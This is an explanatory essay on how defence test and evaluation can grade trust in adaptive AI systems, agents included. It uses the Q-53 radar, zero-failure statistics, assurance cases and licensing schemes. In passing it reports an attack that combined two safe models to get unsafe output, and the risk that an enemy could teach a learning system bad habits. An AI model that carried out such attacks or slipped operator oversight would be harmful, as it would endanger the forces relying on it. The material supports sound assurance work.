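# Graded trust in adaptive AI: how defence test and evaluation judges systems that learn

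## How armed forces test equipment, and what changes when software learns

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out what equipment does before people in uniform depend on it. Testing collects data on how a system behaves, and evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, describes the purpose as understanding systems, improving them and assuring that they are safe and fit for use. For most of the past seventy years, armed forces tested fixed designs, such as aircraft, missiles and radars, and an approval stayed valid until the design changed. This approach works less well for systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI), because many of them change after the test. Developers retrain them, or the systems go on learning in the field or build up a memory of past work. Testers have therefore proposed graded assessments,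 which state how far, for which tasks, in which conditions and for how long people may rely on a system.

### Who tests, and in what order

The developer, usually a contractor, builds the equipment and runs its own trials. In the US Air Force, the programme office that manages the purchase writes a test master plan. For each important measure, the plan sets a threshold (the lowest acceptable value) and an objective (the value the service wants). It also sets the points at which someone must decide whether to continue. Government developmental testers look for faults and check components, subsystems and finally the whole system against the contract and the specification. Operational testers then assess whether typical crews can carry out their mission with the equipment, in conditions as close to combat as a test range allows.

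According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), a system that fails its developmental tests goes back to the engineers, and one that fails its operational tests goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes both goes to the field. The service declares an initial operating capability once an ordinary unit can use the system effectively. It may declare full capability several years later, at which point testing and development end.

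The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose Pentagon office is independent of the services, provides a further check on major US programmes. DOT&E approves the plans for operational tests and gives the Secretary of Defense a separate assessment of the results. A named official, the milestone decision authority, decides what to buy, rather than DOT&E or the test teams, and can weigh the findings against cost and urgency.

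### One radar, from requirement to fielding

The US Army's AN/TPQ-53, or Q-53, is a truck-mounted radar with a crew of five. It detects mortar bombs, shells and rockets in flight and works out where they came from, so that friendly artillery can fire back. The Army required the radar to produce no more than one false target (a report of enemy fire when nobody has fired) per 12 hours of radiating, and to be available 95 percent of the time. It also wanted an 80 percent chance that the radar would average more than 185 hours between system aborts, the failures that take it out of action.

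In April and May 2014 soldiers ran four of the radars through four 72-hour scenarios at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DOT&E's *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar System*, an entry in its annual report for that year, lists ten aborts in 1,152 operating hours. That is an average of 115 hours, but ten failures are few, and luck could move the average a good deal. Testers therefore also work out a cautious lower bound. If failures arrive at random and at a constant rate, the usual bound for *r* failures in *T* hours is

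$$\frac{2T}{\chi^2_{0.80,\,2r+2}} = \frac{2 \times 1152}{27.3} \approx 84 \text{ hours}$$

where the divisor is the 80th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 2*r* + 2 degrees of freedom. DOT&E's own figure is 84 hours, against the 185 that the Army required. By the same formula the radars could have passed only with three aborts or fewer. The arithmetic assumes a constant failure rate, which is to say that the radar on the last day is the same radar as on the first.

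DOT&E judged the Q-53 suitable for field use, because soldiers fixed most failures in under half an hour and the radar was available 99 percent of the time. It also judged the radar not effective, and not survivable against a persistent cyber threat. The effectiveness verdict was based partly on the radar's difficulty in locating projectiles that several weapons fired in a volley. The Army had never set a written requirement for that ability, but DOT&E added volleys to the test because they are an established technique. Even for conventional equipment, the verdict depended on DOT&E's view of the mission as well as on numerical requirements.

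The Army's Program Executive Officer for Missiles and Space, who had authority over full-rate production, postponed it. The contractor changed the software, developmental testers checked the changes early in 2015, and soldiers took part in a dress rehearsal in March. In June, crews operated two radars through five more 72-hour scenarios, one of them under electronic and cyber attack. The table compares the 2014 results with those in DOT&E's 2015 entry, *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar*.

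| Measure | Army requirement | 2014 test | 2015 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False targets per 12 radiating hours, 90-degree normal mode | at most 1 | 20 | 0.7 |
| False targets, 90-degree short-range mode | at most 1 | 32 | 6.6 |
| False targets, 360-degree mode | at most 1 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Availability | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Hours between aborts (80% chance of a higher average) | 185 | 84 | requirement not met |

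In the second evaluation, DOT&E found the radar effective against single shots and volley-fired artillery (with problems in the 360-degree mode), but ineffective against volley-fired mortars. Nobody had tested it against volley-fired rockets. The radar often mistook rockets and artillery for mortars. Its false-target rate rose near an air station, and an error in its terrain calculations let some projectiles pass below the beam in 18 of 188 missions.

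On 22 December 2015 the Program Executive Officer still approved full-rate production and assessed the radar as effective, suitable and survivable. In *Counter fire radar struggles against volley fired mortars* (2016), an Army spokesman told Defense News that DOT&E "fully supported" the decision. He cited the good record of early radars that the Army had already sent to Iraq and Afghanistan, and further tests that it planned for fiscal year 2019.

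The Army later changed the reliability threshold, which reflects its judgment of how much failure a mission can tolerate. The Department of Defense's *AN/TPQ-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar* (2019) lists thresholds from a requirements document of October 2016: 90 percent availability and a mean of 91 hours between aborts. The 91-hour figure comes from the Army's new requirement for about a 70 percent chance that at least one of two radars gets through a 72-hour mission without an abort. A single radar with that mean has a probability of e^(−72/91), or about 45 percent, of doing so, which gives about 70 percent for at least one of two. The average for the 2014 radars would have met the 91-hour threshold, but the cautious bound would have fallen just short.

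So the evidence on the Q-53 varied by munition, mode and place, and only the decision was a yes or a no. Users can still treat such an approval as a plain yes, mainly because the design they receive will perform next year as it did on the test range. They can also be taught its limits, as aircrews are through testers' warnings, classes and simulators. The testers' record is another reason. The National Academies committee attributes aircrews' trust in newly approved equipment to seventy years of work with a test community that follows a familiar sequence and fixes what fails. The committee observes that people typically think of trust in hardware as a yes or a no.

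That approval does not extend to a redesigned system. By 2021 the Army had given the Q-53 new hardware and software to extend its range, and early developmental data looked better than the 2015 data. DOT&E still declined to judge the new version's effectiveness, and in *AN/TPQ-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar* it recommended another operational test. Years can pass between versions of a radar, but the UK Ministry of Defence expects that some software-defined or highly automated systems will need updates within minutes or hours, which leaves little time for a separate check before each update.

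### Three ways a system can change after the test

In ordinary software, a programmer writes out the procedure. In machine learning, as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains, developers let a model learn a procedure from a large number of examples, with corrections when its output is wrong. To help the Q-53 tell rockets from mortars, for example, a programmer might write rules about speed and arc. With machine learning, developers would collect thousands of recorded tracks, label each with the weapon that fired it, and have a computer adjust the model's parameters (numerical settings, often millions of them) until the model's answers matched the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and usually nobody can work it out by looking at the parameters.

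If developers lock a trained model's parameters, it stays as it was when tested. Many systems use a frozen model for a while and then replace it with a newer one. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) describes a cycle in which operators use the model on new data, someone notices that its performance has slipped, developers retrain it with data from the field, and testers must evaluate the new version before its release. For mission-critical and safety-critical systems, the National Academies committee wants an operational test before any substantive update reaches the field, if necessary a small one in simulation. It expects later versions to need less testing than early ones. Testers of a frozen model have a fixed version to examine, but it is hard to decide how much of the evidence on the old version still counts for the new one.

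Other models keep learning while they work. Such a radar might adjust its own classifier after every confirmed engagement, so two radars that were identical when they left the factory would differ after a month in different valleys. The National Academies committee calls continuous learning "particularly vexing for testing", because the system under test keeps changing. There is also no release date to prompt a retest. The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to allow for performance changing over time and, when they repeat earlier tests, to look at the worst cases as well as the average.

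An agent's behaviour can change without any retraining. An agent, in the current sense, is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps and calls on other software as it goes. Some agents keep notes, which become part of their later input. For example, an agent that sorts intelligence reports for a headquarters might store a note that one sensor gives false alarms. From then on it may rank that sensor's reports lower, rightly or wrongly. Its parameters, code and version number are the same as on the day of the test, so comparing software versions would not reveal the change.

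The Pentagon's developmental-test office, in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past". That is an overstatement for frozen models, which don't change within a release, but it is about right for models that learn in use. It also applies to agents if testers count memory as part of the configuration, and they probably should, because the memory can alter what the agent does.

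### Trust, trustworthiness and "baseline"

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system will perform as needed in stated conditions. People can trust a system more or less than its trustworthiness warrants. DOT&E warned in 2015 that Q-53 operators could not tell real targets from false ones and might lose confidence in the radar as a result. A crew that has chased false targets beside an airfield may start to ignore the radar where it is accurate. If the radar has worked well for a month, another crew may rely on it against mortar volleys, which it often misses. Testers hope to produce calibrated trust, which matches the system's trustworthiness in the situation at hand.

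David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, has proposed definitions that the National Academies committee recommends to the Air Force. He defines a system as trustworthy to the extent that, when used correctly, it dependably does its job well and avoids undesirable behaviour, and to the extent that its intended users will dependably use it correctly. An accurate model that leads its operators to misuse it falls short of the second condition. Tate calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. An official still has to decide whether to authorise the system, but the authorisation covers only those contexts, and the confidence behind it is a matter of degree. Conventional testing stops when a system reaches full operational capability, but the committee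 adds that users never finish calibrating their confidence in the system.

The committee also blames the lack of an established "baseline" for AI testing for some of the difficulty in building trust between testers and operators. People in the field use that word for at least three things:

- A *testing baseline* is a set of methods, measures and thresholds that testers and users accept as the minimum for a class of system. This is what the committee found missing for AI.
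- *Reference performance* is how well the people or the older system that the AI would replace or assist do the same task. DOT&E had this sense in mind when it described a 2021 trial of the extended-range Q-53 as providing "baseline performance" for comparison with a later upgrade. For AI, the National Academies committee suggests asking whether a person with the system does better than the person alone, the AI alone or the previous version of the pair. It concedes that early models often do worse than whatever they are supposed to replace.
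- The *tested configuration* is the exact version of model, data, software and settings from which the test evidence came.

A tester may know exactly which version of a system ran, and may have shown that it beats an unaided crew, but still have no agreed standard for how large the margin should be or how many trials are enough. If the system is adaptive, the version the operator uses may also no longer be the one she tested. This raises the question of what a tester can responsibly tell an operator about a system that will change after the test.

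## Theory: what a pass or fail verdict assumes

The simplest pass or fail test in engineering is the zero-failure test, also called a success-run test, which a system passes only if it completes a fixed number of trials without a failure. The arithmetic behind it is short, but it depends on conditions that an adaptive system may not meet.

### Counting faultless trials

Let *R* be the reliability that the buyer requires, meaning the chance that the system succeeds in any one trial. If a system's true reliability is exactly *R* and the trials are independent, its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, and a worse system has a smaller chance. The tester wants few inadequate systems to get through. She therefore picks a confidence level *C* and runs enough trials to bring that chance down to 1 − *C*:

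$$R^n \le 1 - C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

At 90 percent confidence and 95 percent reliability, the fraction is 44.9, so she needs 45 faultless trials. At the same confidence, she needs 230 for 99 percent reliability and 2,302 for 99.9 percent. Factories use the same formula to decide how many items to sample. Jose (2023), in a column for Quality Digest, gives 22 samples for 90 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence, and 59 for 95 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence.

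A pass or fail verdict rests on probabilities. A system with a true reliability of 95 percent has a one in ten chance of passing the 45-trial test. A system with 99 percent, much better than the buyer asked for, has a 36 percent chance of failing it. After one failure, the formula no longer applies. The website Accendo Reliability warns against changing the confidence level at that point, a practice the writer's data-analysis professor called "evil". A tester who expects an occasional failure has to allow for it in advance. Allowing one failure increases the 45-trial test to 77 trials and the 230-trial test to 388.

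The 2014 calculation for the Q-53 radar used the same reasoning with hours in place of trials. When there are no failures, its chi-squared bound reduces to *T* divided by −ln(1 − *C*), where *T* is the total test hours and *C* is the confidence level. So about 298 hours without an abort would have met the Army's 185-hour requirement at 80 percent confidence. The radars ran for nearly four times as long, but some aborts occurred.

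### When 45 trials count for fewer

Multiplying the chances together is valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose a tester checks a drone's target recognition on nine flights, with five runs per flight, and the light, ground and target stay the same throughout each flight. If the five runs in a flight always succeed or fail together, the 45 runs count as only nine trials. Nine successes show at least 77 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence.

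Software test results are prone to being dependent, because a fault that a particular input triggers tends to recur whenever that input does. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examine a nuclear power plant's safety-protection system that shows no failures in testing. They vary how sceptical the assessor is about independence, and conclude that assuming it can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Software with an unacceptably high failure rate can still be very likely to complete a long test without failing. They address this by including doubt about independence in the calculation.

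An agent with a memory breaks independence more directly, because what it stores in trial 12 can change what it does in trial 13. The tester can wipe the memory before each trial, but then she is testing the agent without the memory it will have in service.

The conditions of the trials matter too, because *R* is an average over whatever mix of conditions the tester used. Schenkelberg (2015), discussing how to read a supplier's results, has in mind a test that reproduces the stresses of shipping. If the test leaves out the vibration of a lorry, 22 successes are poor evidence that items will survive shipping. Suppose the drone's 45 trials are independent, but 40 took place by day and 5 by night. A unit can conclude from the five night trials, at 90 percent confidence, only that the drone recognises targets at night at least 63 percent of the time. Testers can match the mix to expected use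 if they know what use to expect, but in war that depends partly on the enemy.

### What an update does to the count

*R* also belongs to one particular item. After an update there is, strictly speaking, a new item with no trials behind it.

Suppose a developer releases a new version of a system every week and a test team runs 30 independent trials on each version. After a year the team has run 1,560 trials without a failure. If all the trials count as tests of one system, they demonstrate 99.85 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence. If each version must be judged on its own 30 trials, the team cannot demonstrate more than 93 percent for any version at the same confidence. Which figure applies depends on whether the team can justify counting trials of earlier versions towards the current one.

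The usual justification is that the new version is no worse than the old one. If that is certain, the old trials count in full as evidence for the new version. If the new version were less than 99 percent reliable, the old one would be too, and would have had less than a one in ten chance of passing its 230 trials. Engineers have long reasoned this way about machinery. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues note in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that assessors typically use the failure histories of older systems for mechanical or hardware-only equipment, and that software brings its own difficulties. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) point out in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that related claims, under names such as "proven-in-use" and "globally-at-least-equivalent", appear when authorities certify or license critical systems.

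Testers cannot be certain that an update did no harm, so they need a way to decide how much of the old evidence to keep. Existing safety frameworks try to ensure that changes do not make a system less safe, but according to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), they do not specify how much weight to give an assessor's belief that a change was harmless once new data arrive. The paper applies conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend and then uses the worst case consistent with them. Its example is an autonomous vehicle that stays in one city while the seasons change. If the assessor has grounds to believe that the new conditions are at least as safe as the old, the earlier driving record reduces how much new driving she needs.

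*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) covers new versions of a vehicle as well as new surroundings. It treats the failure rates before and after such a change as two unknowns, and lets the assessor use partial knowledge of how they are related. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on another approach, "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers deploy vehicles in stages. They predict failure-free driving only over a limited future period, and tighten the prediction as safe driving accumulates.

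In a simplified calculation, a tester believes there is an 80 percent chance that an update left a system at 99 percent reliability and a 20 percent chance that it damaged the system. She wants to reduce the probability of damage to 10 percent. If a damaged system would succeed in 90 percent of trials, she needs nine faultless trials. If it would succeed in 98 percent, she needs 80, so subtle damage requires nearly nine times as many trials as obvious damage. Both figures are far below 230, but she needs grounds for the initial 80 percent.

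With ordinary software, a programmer can point to the lines that changed and argue, sometimes wrongly, that the rest will behave as before. Retraining can change every parameter in a model, and the new model may do better on average while failing in some cases that the old one got right. A tester can run recorded data through both versions overnight and compare them case by case. For a classifier, this takes little effort and is probably the best available support for the claim that the new version is no worse than the old. It works less well for a system whose actions affect its later inputs, because a recording doesn't show what would have followed a turn that the old version never made.

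### Why an aircraft needs fewer test points

The zero-failure test requires no understanding of how a system works, but it takes many trials. Engineers who understand the system can use fewer. For example, an aircraft's stall speed, below which its wings can no longer hold it up in level flight, rises with the square root of its weight if all else is equal. If an aircraft stalls at 100 knots when it weighs 10 tonnes, the formula gives 110 knots at 12.1 tonnes and 120 knots at 14.4. Instead of flying at every weight, a test team can interpolate: measure the stall speed at the lowest and highest weights, calculate the values in between, and check one or two of them in flight.

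In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) explain why engineers can judge an aircraft from a limited number of tests. Aerospace engineers are very confident that the factors they vary in a test are the ones that change an aircraft's performance. Most of their uncertainty comes from imprecise measurement, the way the team ran the test, or factors it failed to record. They can therefore spread their test points thinly, test near the edges of the flight envelope, and infer that the aircraft is safe between those points and will fail beyond them. This can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Ten factors with five settings each make almost ten million combinations, but if every factor has a straight-line effect and the effects simply add up, eleven numbers describe them all. A few dozen test points would usually give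 a decent estimate of those numbers.

With a learned model, testers can vary the weather, the range and the type of target, but they cannot assume that the model responds to those things. Porter and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. In many places the ground rises at the edge of the road, at a kerb or a bank. A car that has learned to look for the rise will find the edge in tests, but will drive off a cliff, where the ground falls away. The car processes the cliff just as it processed every other road, and the testers had misunderstood what it was doing even when it passed. Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to look for any behaviour they failed to predict, including good behaviour, because an unexplained success weakens the case for interpolation as much as a failure does.

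The Department of Defense's developmental-test office says testers can comprehensively test a system with many possible states only if they can describe its performance envelope, which lets them interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them. The office attributes the difficulty of doing this for machine learning to "the absence of an underlying theory", and adds that such systems often change their behaviour chaotically when inputs vary slightly. The department's guidebook also mentions the complex way a model's output depends on its training data.

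Statisticians can use theory to put limits on a model's average error when future cases come from the same source as the test cases. But testers cannot use this average to predict how the model will behave at a particular point between two tests, which they need to do to interpolate. If a tiny change in the input can flip the model's answer, they do not know how far from a tested input the result still holds.

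Porter and colleagues think testers should obtain a model of how the system makes decisions and check that model as they would any other predictive tool. They compare a pressure mine with a sentry robot that shoots at enemies who come too close. The two have much the same task, but testers know what sets off the mine and can infer without any trials that it does not distinguish valid targets from others. For the robot, they would have to find out which criteria it uses. This is easier if the designers built it from separate modules with readable intermediate results than if it is one large neural network. Where testers cannot get such a model, they have to go back to counting trials, and each update may reset the count to zero.

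### Eight assumptions behind 240 testing practices

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask how far testers can fulfil such a promise with current methods.

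The researchers screened 26 documents, mainly from US, UK and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. A practice counted if the document described it in enough detail to show what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. From each description, they worked out what the method assumes about the system under test, keeping only assumptions that the document stated or directly implied. They then compared these assumptions with seven properties of agents, such as persistent memory and the freedom to choose sources. A dozen interviews in July and August 2026, with people from operational testing, defence acquisition, AI evaluation and military AI policy, helped them interpret the documents. They ended up with eight assumptions in four groups.

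| Group | What established methods assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and let one case stand for each class |
| | Testers can specify the inputs when they design the test |
| | The platforms, services and tools that the system connects to have a fixed boundary before deployment |
| Stability | Repeated trials under the same conditions are independent draws from a stable process |
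| | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change to the configuration |
| | The objective stays the same from the design of the test to the end of the run |
| Composability | A component's behaviour in its own tests is a reliable guide to its behaviour in the whole, and testers can reason from the parts to the whole |
| Supervisability | An operator has the understanding, authority and time to stop unacceptable behaviour |

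Stability includes two assumptions of the zero-failure test, that trials are independent and that the item tested does not change. The paper uses invented scenarios from command and control, the work of directing forces on a mission, to illustrate how agents strain the assumptions.

For specifiability, they imagine an agent that recommends how to allocate units. One of its proposals moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and another removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are unit reassignments, so a tester who groups cases by type would put them in one class and might sample only the harmless one.

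In the example for stability, an agent maintains a naval task group's picture of its surroundings and passes it from one watch to the next. The agent includes its own inferences without marking them as such, so the officer who takes over cannot tell which contacts a sensor detected and which the agent inferred. Nothing prompts a retest, because nobody has changed the software. Freezing the memory would keep the certified configuration, but the navy would lose the continuity for which it wanted the agent.

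In the composability example, a planning agent hands supply, strike and intelligence collection to three subordinate agents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions and timetables. No test of a single agent could reveal the fault, because it exists only in the combination. There is some experimental evidence that combining safe components can produce an unsafe system. Richard and colleagues cite work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in which an attacker who combined two apparently safe models obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent using either model alone. That was a deliberate attack, very different from the use of a headquarters planning system, but it undermines any general rule that test results for components carry over to the whole system.

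In the case of supervisability, an officer approves reallocations as fast as an agent produces them, and she has the least time to check them when the fighting is heaviest. Her approval rate will rise if the agent improves or if she stops reading them, so a tester cannot tell from a high rate which has happened.

An assurance case needs a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them. Richard and colleagues conclude that the weakness is in the argument from test to field. Testers of agents can still write down what the system must do and record what it did, but they can no longer infer its behaviour in service from its behaviour on the test range. A programme can therefore complete every test in its plan and still have little basis for expecting the same results in the field. The team with the weekly releases was in this position because it had 1,560 good trials but no justification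 for adding them together.

The authors believe that narrower claims can survive, for instance that people can rely on an agent in one delimited advisory role, or that a rule check will precede any high-consequence action. They make even these depend on mature methods, and many of the candidates are still at the preprint stage. (Some of those candidates would detect and correct changes while the system is in use.)

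The paper is a literature review, and its authors tested no agents. They say that they mostly infer how agents strain testing methods from descriptions of both. They read public documents, so classified programmes or unwritten practice at test ranges may already deal with some of the gaps. They found their interviewees through personal relationships. They also leave out conventional machine learning. A frozen classifier in a radar has a fixed objective and a fixed set of connections, and satisfies several of the eight assumptions reasonably well. Supervisability is on the list, but the authors do not assess whether testers can recover it, because that would take studies of operators and a stable measure of the system's performance to compare with operators' reliance on it. The review is most useful as a guide to where evidence about agents may fail to carry over, but it has no data on how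 often this happens.

### How binary is trust in hardware?

Testers already express trust in hardware by degrees. The zero-failure test is a standard tool for hardware, and "95 percent reliable at 90 percent confidence" is a graded statement. The National Academies committee's description of trust in hardware as yes-or-no may be typical of users, but it is greatly exaggerated for testers. Hardware also changes after the test. Bearings wear, batteries lose capacity and mechanics fit replacement parts, so armed forces inspect equipment at intervals instead of relying on the original trials.

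Aircraft receive clearance in stages. The National Academies committee describes developmental testing as centred on safety of flight, and operational testing on tactics and operating concepts. Test pilots begin well inside the expected limits of speed and altitude and work outwards as results come in. Large software systems have gone through stages too. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, retired general Jack Shanahan, first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, recalls systems that the Air Force upgraded in "blocks" every couple of years. Each block went through developmental tests, operational tests, initial fielding and follow-on fielding.

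Operational test reports also state limitations, as those on the Q-53 did. Porter and colleagues argue that the purpose of testing is to establish where a system performs better and where it performs worse, not to reach a binary "adequate/inadequate" evaluation. They say this about testing in general before they turn to AI. The decision to buy is binary, and perhaps so is the attitude of a crew that has never had reason to doubt its equipment. But testers on aircraft programmes already grade performance, so they are unlikely to accept that graded assessment is a break with hardware practice.

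Despite this objection, adaptive AI still differs from mechanical systems in how quickly and predictably it changes. Shanahan expects AI updates to arrive "in hours and days, not months and years", and an agent's memory can change its behaviour with no update at all. A bearing also changes without notice, but engineers know roughly how fast it wears and can take it out to inspect it. When they fit a stronger engine to an aircraft, they can calculate which earlier test results still hold, but nobody can do that for a retrained model.

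Limits are also harder to express for a learned model. A pilot's limits are stated in knots, feet and multiples of gravity, most of which she can read off her instruments. A learned model's failures may depend on a feature that nobody has identified, such as the slope of the ground at the edge of the road. The tester can then report a failure rate but cannot tell the operator what warning sign to watch for.

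An armed force could avoid much of this by freezing the system, retesting it every couple of years and treating it like a radar. Shanahan argues that an AI system without regular updates is "going to go stale", especially in a war, because the adversary will find ways to corrupt it. He thinks the result could be worse than having no AI. A commander may therefore have to choose between an old version with strong evidence from last year's conditions and a new one with only weak evidence from current conditions. The better choice depends on how fast the enemy adapts and how often updates do harm, and no number of faultless trials on the old version will measure either.

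## Proposed schemes for graded approval

If testers can defend only narrow claims about a system that changes, an armed force can approve it for narrow uses and extend the approval as evidence comes in. Researchers in or connected to the US Department of Defense have proposed three main ways to do this: licences, assurance cases and readiness scales.

### Licensing a drone like a driver

Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, proposed licensing military systems in much the same way as drivers. A driving licence covers certain vehicles on public roads, but not buses or motorcycles, and the authority grants it on evidence such as age, a driving course, a road test and past record. A military system's licence would permit it to carry out specified missions in specified environments when operated in a specified way. The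 licence would mean that the authority had enough assurance for that use, though not proof "beyond all doubt".

One example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route to a target. High winds push it off its path and disrupt its estimates of its own speed, which is most dangerous near trees, buildings and power lines. The authority might first license the drone for light winds over flat ground. It could then extend the licence to either stronger winds or obstacles, and later to both together. The service could field the drone as soon as the licensed part of the job was useful, and those flights would supply evidence for a wider licence.

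The licence would often cover people and machines as a team, and some ways of sharing the work would qualify before others. Tate and colleagues note in a companion volume that validation may be hardest midway between remote control and full autonomy. A shared task needs a great deal of exchange between operator and machine, while the two extremes need little.

For each important property, testers build an assurance case (a "dependability case" in the licensing scheme). The evidence can include mathematical proofs about the software, test results, earlier certificates for related claims and the system's record in similar conditions. To score behaviour, testers need what Tate and colleagues call a normative oracle: a standard of good behaviour, a method for comparing the system with it, and a way to express the result. The oracle does not have to specify the best action in advance. For example,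 testers can easily see that a vehicle got stuck on rough ground, even if a good route was hard to choose.

Graded approval needs more than a count of collisions. *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) calls for instruments that show why a machine hit a tree. The machine may have failed to see the tree, recognise it, understand that trees are impassable or plan a way round, or it may have chosen to hit the tree to avoid something worse. Different faults call for different restrictions. A drone that misses trees at dusk could keep its approval for daylight flight, but one that plans badly might hit them in daylight too. Such instruments would also help with the car that drives well until it meets a cliff, because testers could see that it had been passing its tests for the wrong reason.

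For systems that learn in use, the licence can also limit how much they learn and where. Tate and colleagues describe an aircraft that, after its brakes overheat on landing, approaches more slowly or brakes more gently the next time. Testers can measure how the aircraft performs with learning switched off, but they still have to test it with learning on. They must also consider that an enemy could teach the system a bad habit when little is at stake and exploit it later.

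After the system learns or receives an upgrade, testers repeat selected tests and license the new configuration. They might do this at set intervals, after particular events, or both. The new licence may be wider or narrower than the old one. If it is narrower, operators may be able to restore the version they first received. An onboard monitor could trigger a recall if the system's decisions began to diverge from the oracle.

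Much of this had not been invented by 2016. Tate and colleagues judged existing methods insufficient for fielding systems that learn, and said that their proposed testbed needed more detailed work before anyone could build it. Tate also wants to remove the distinctions among developmental, operational and acceptance testing so that evidence can accumulate across all of them. DOT&E's verdicts on the Q-53 were taken seriously partly because the office was independent of the developers, so a merged process would need some other source of independence.

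### From a claim to a wind limit

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, focus on the reasons for an approval. The top-level claim for every system in their scheme is that, within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers divide this into smaller claims and build an assurance case for each.

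In the preparation phase, the developers record the system's mission, expected use, foreseeable misuse and AI components. They write the claims, decide what evidence each one needs and set rules for reviewing it. They also plan how to monitor and reassess the system in service. In the next phase, they establish assurance by testing the system, fixing the problems they find, checking the fixes and submitting the case for review. They repeat these steps until the stakeholders accept the top-level claim. They then maintain assurance by monitoring performance, collecting operators' comments and controlling versions. They reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when an unanticipated risk is found.

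A system counts as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it. A system is either assured or not, but the scope of the claim and the strength of the evidence for the smaller claims beneath it can vary by degree.

Kapusta and colleagues give no worked example, so this one uses the reconnaissance drone and invented figures. Suppose the claim is that, by day and in winds of up to 5 metres per second (about 10 knots), the drone will not fly into trees or buildings. Tests show that its camera and model reliably detect both from 60 metres away. The drone flies at 15 metres per second through the air, takes one second to react to an obstacle, and then slows by 5 metres per second every second.

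The argument is that the drone will stop in time if it detects an obstacle from further away than the distance it needs to react and brake. At a ground speed of *v* metres per second, that distance in metres is

$$d = v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5}$$

In still air, the drone needs 37.5 metres to stop. A tailwind of 5 metres per second raises its ground speed to 20 metres per second and its stopping distance to exactly 60 metres. With a tailwind of 10 metres per second, it needs 87.5 metres and will hit the tree. The wind limit in the claim therefore follows from the evidence, although a cautious tester would set it lower to leave a margin. She would also fly the drone at real trees, because the formula holds only if the drone brakes equally well in any wind and nothing else goes wrong.

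Suppose the developer retrains the model for winter, and the new version detects trees reliably only from 45 metres. A pass or fail test at the old wind limit would show that the drone had failed, but the assurance case also helps officials decide what to do. The drone can stop within 45 metres from a ground speed of up to 16.8 metres per second, so officials could lower the wind limit to 1.8 metres per second, which is almost calm. They could instead keep the old limit and reduce the drone's airspeed to 11.8 metres per second, or they could reject the update. The evidence about braking and reaction time still holds if the update did not affect them.

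Engineers had already tried to formalise arguments of this kind for adaptive systems, using a model from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Toulmin separated a claim from the evidence for it and from the "warrant", which is the reason the evidence supports the claim. He also included rebuttals, the circumstances in which the warrant fails. In the drone's case, the stopping-distance formula is the warrant, and a power line is a rebuttal, because the camera may not detect a thin wire until the drone is 15 metres away. Testers would have to either show that the drone can avoid wires or exclude areas that have them.

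SERC's *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), a report by researchers at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, adds probabilities to Toulmin's model. An assessor states how likely the evidence is to be true and how likely the warrant is to apply in the present case. The researchers use these probabilities to estimate the value of a physical test when a simulation has produced a result but an expert distrusts the simulation.

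A much simpler calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose an official thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the simulation is right and the drone is safe. Fielding a safe drone would bring a benefit of $10 million, and fielding an unsafe one would cost $40 million. On average she would lose $5 million by fielding it now, so she should not. If a flight test could show for certain whether the drone is safe, she would field it only if it was, for an average gain of $7 million before the cost of the test, so the test is worth running if it costs less than $7 million.

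An assurance case can be no stronger than its warrant, and Richard and colleagues found the warrant to be the weakest part of the case for agents. Nobody has an equivalent of the stopping-distance formula for an agent that recommends where to send a maintenance unit.

### Readiness levels for AI

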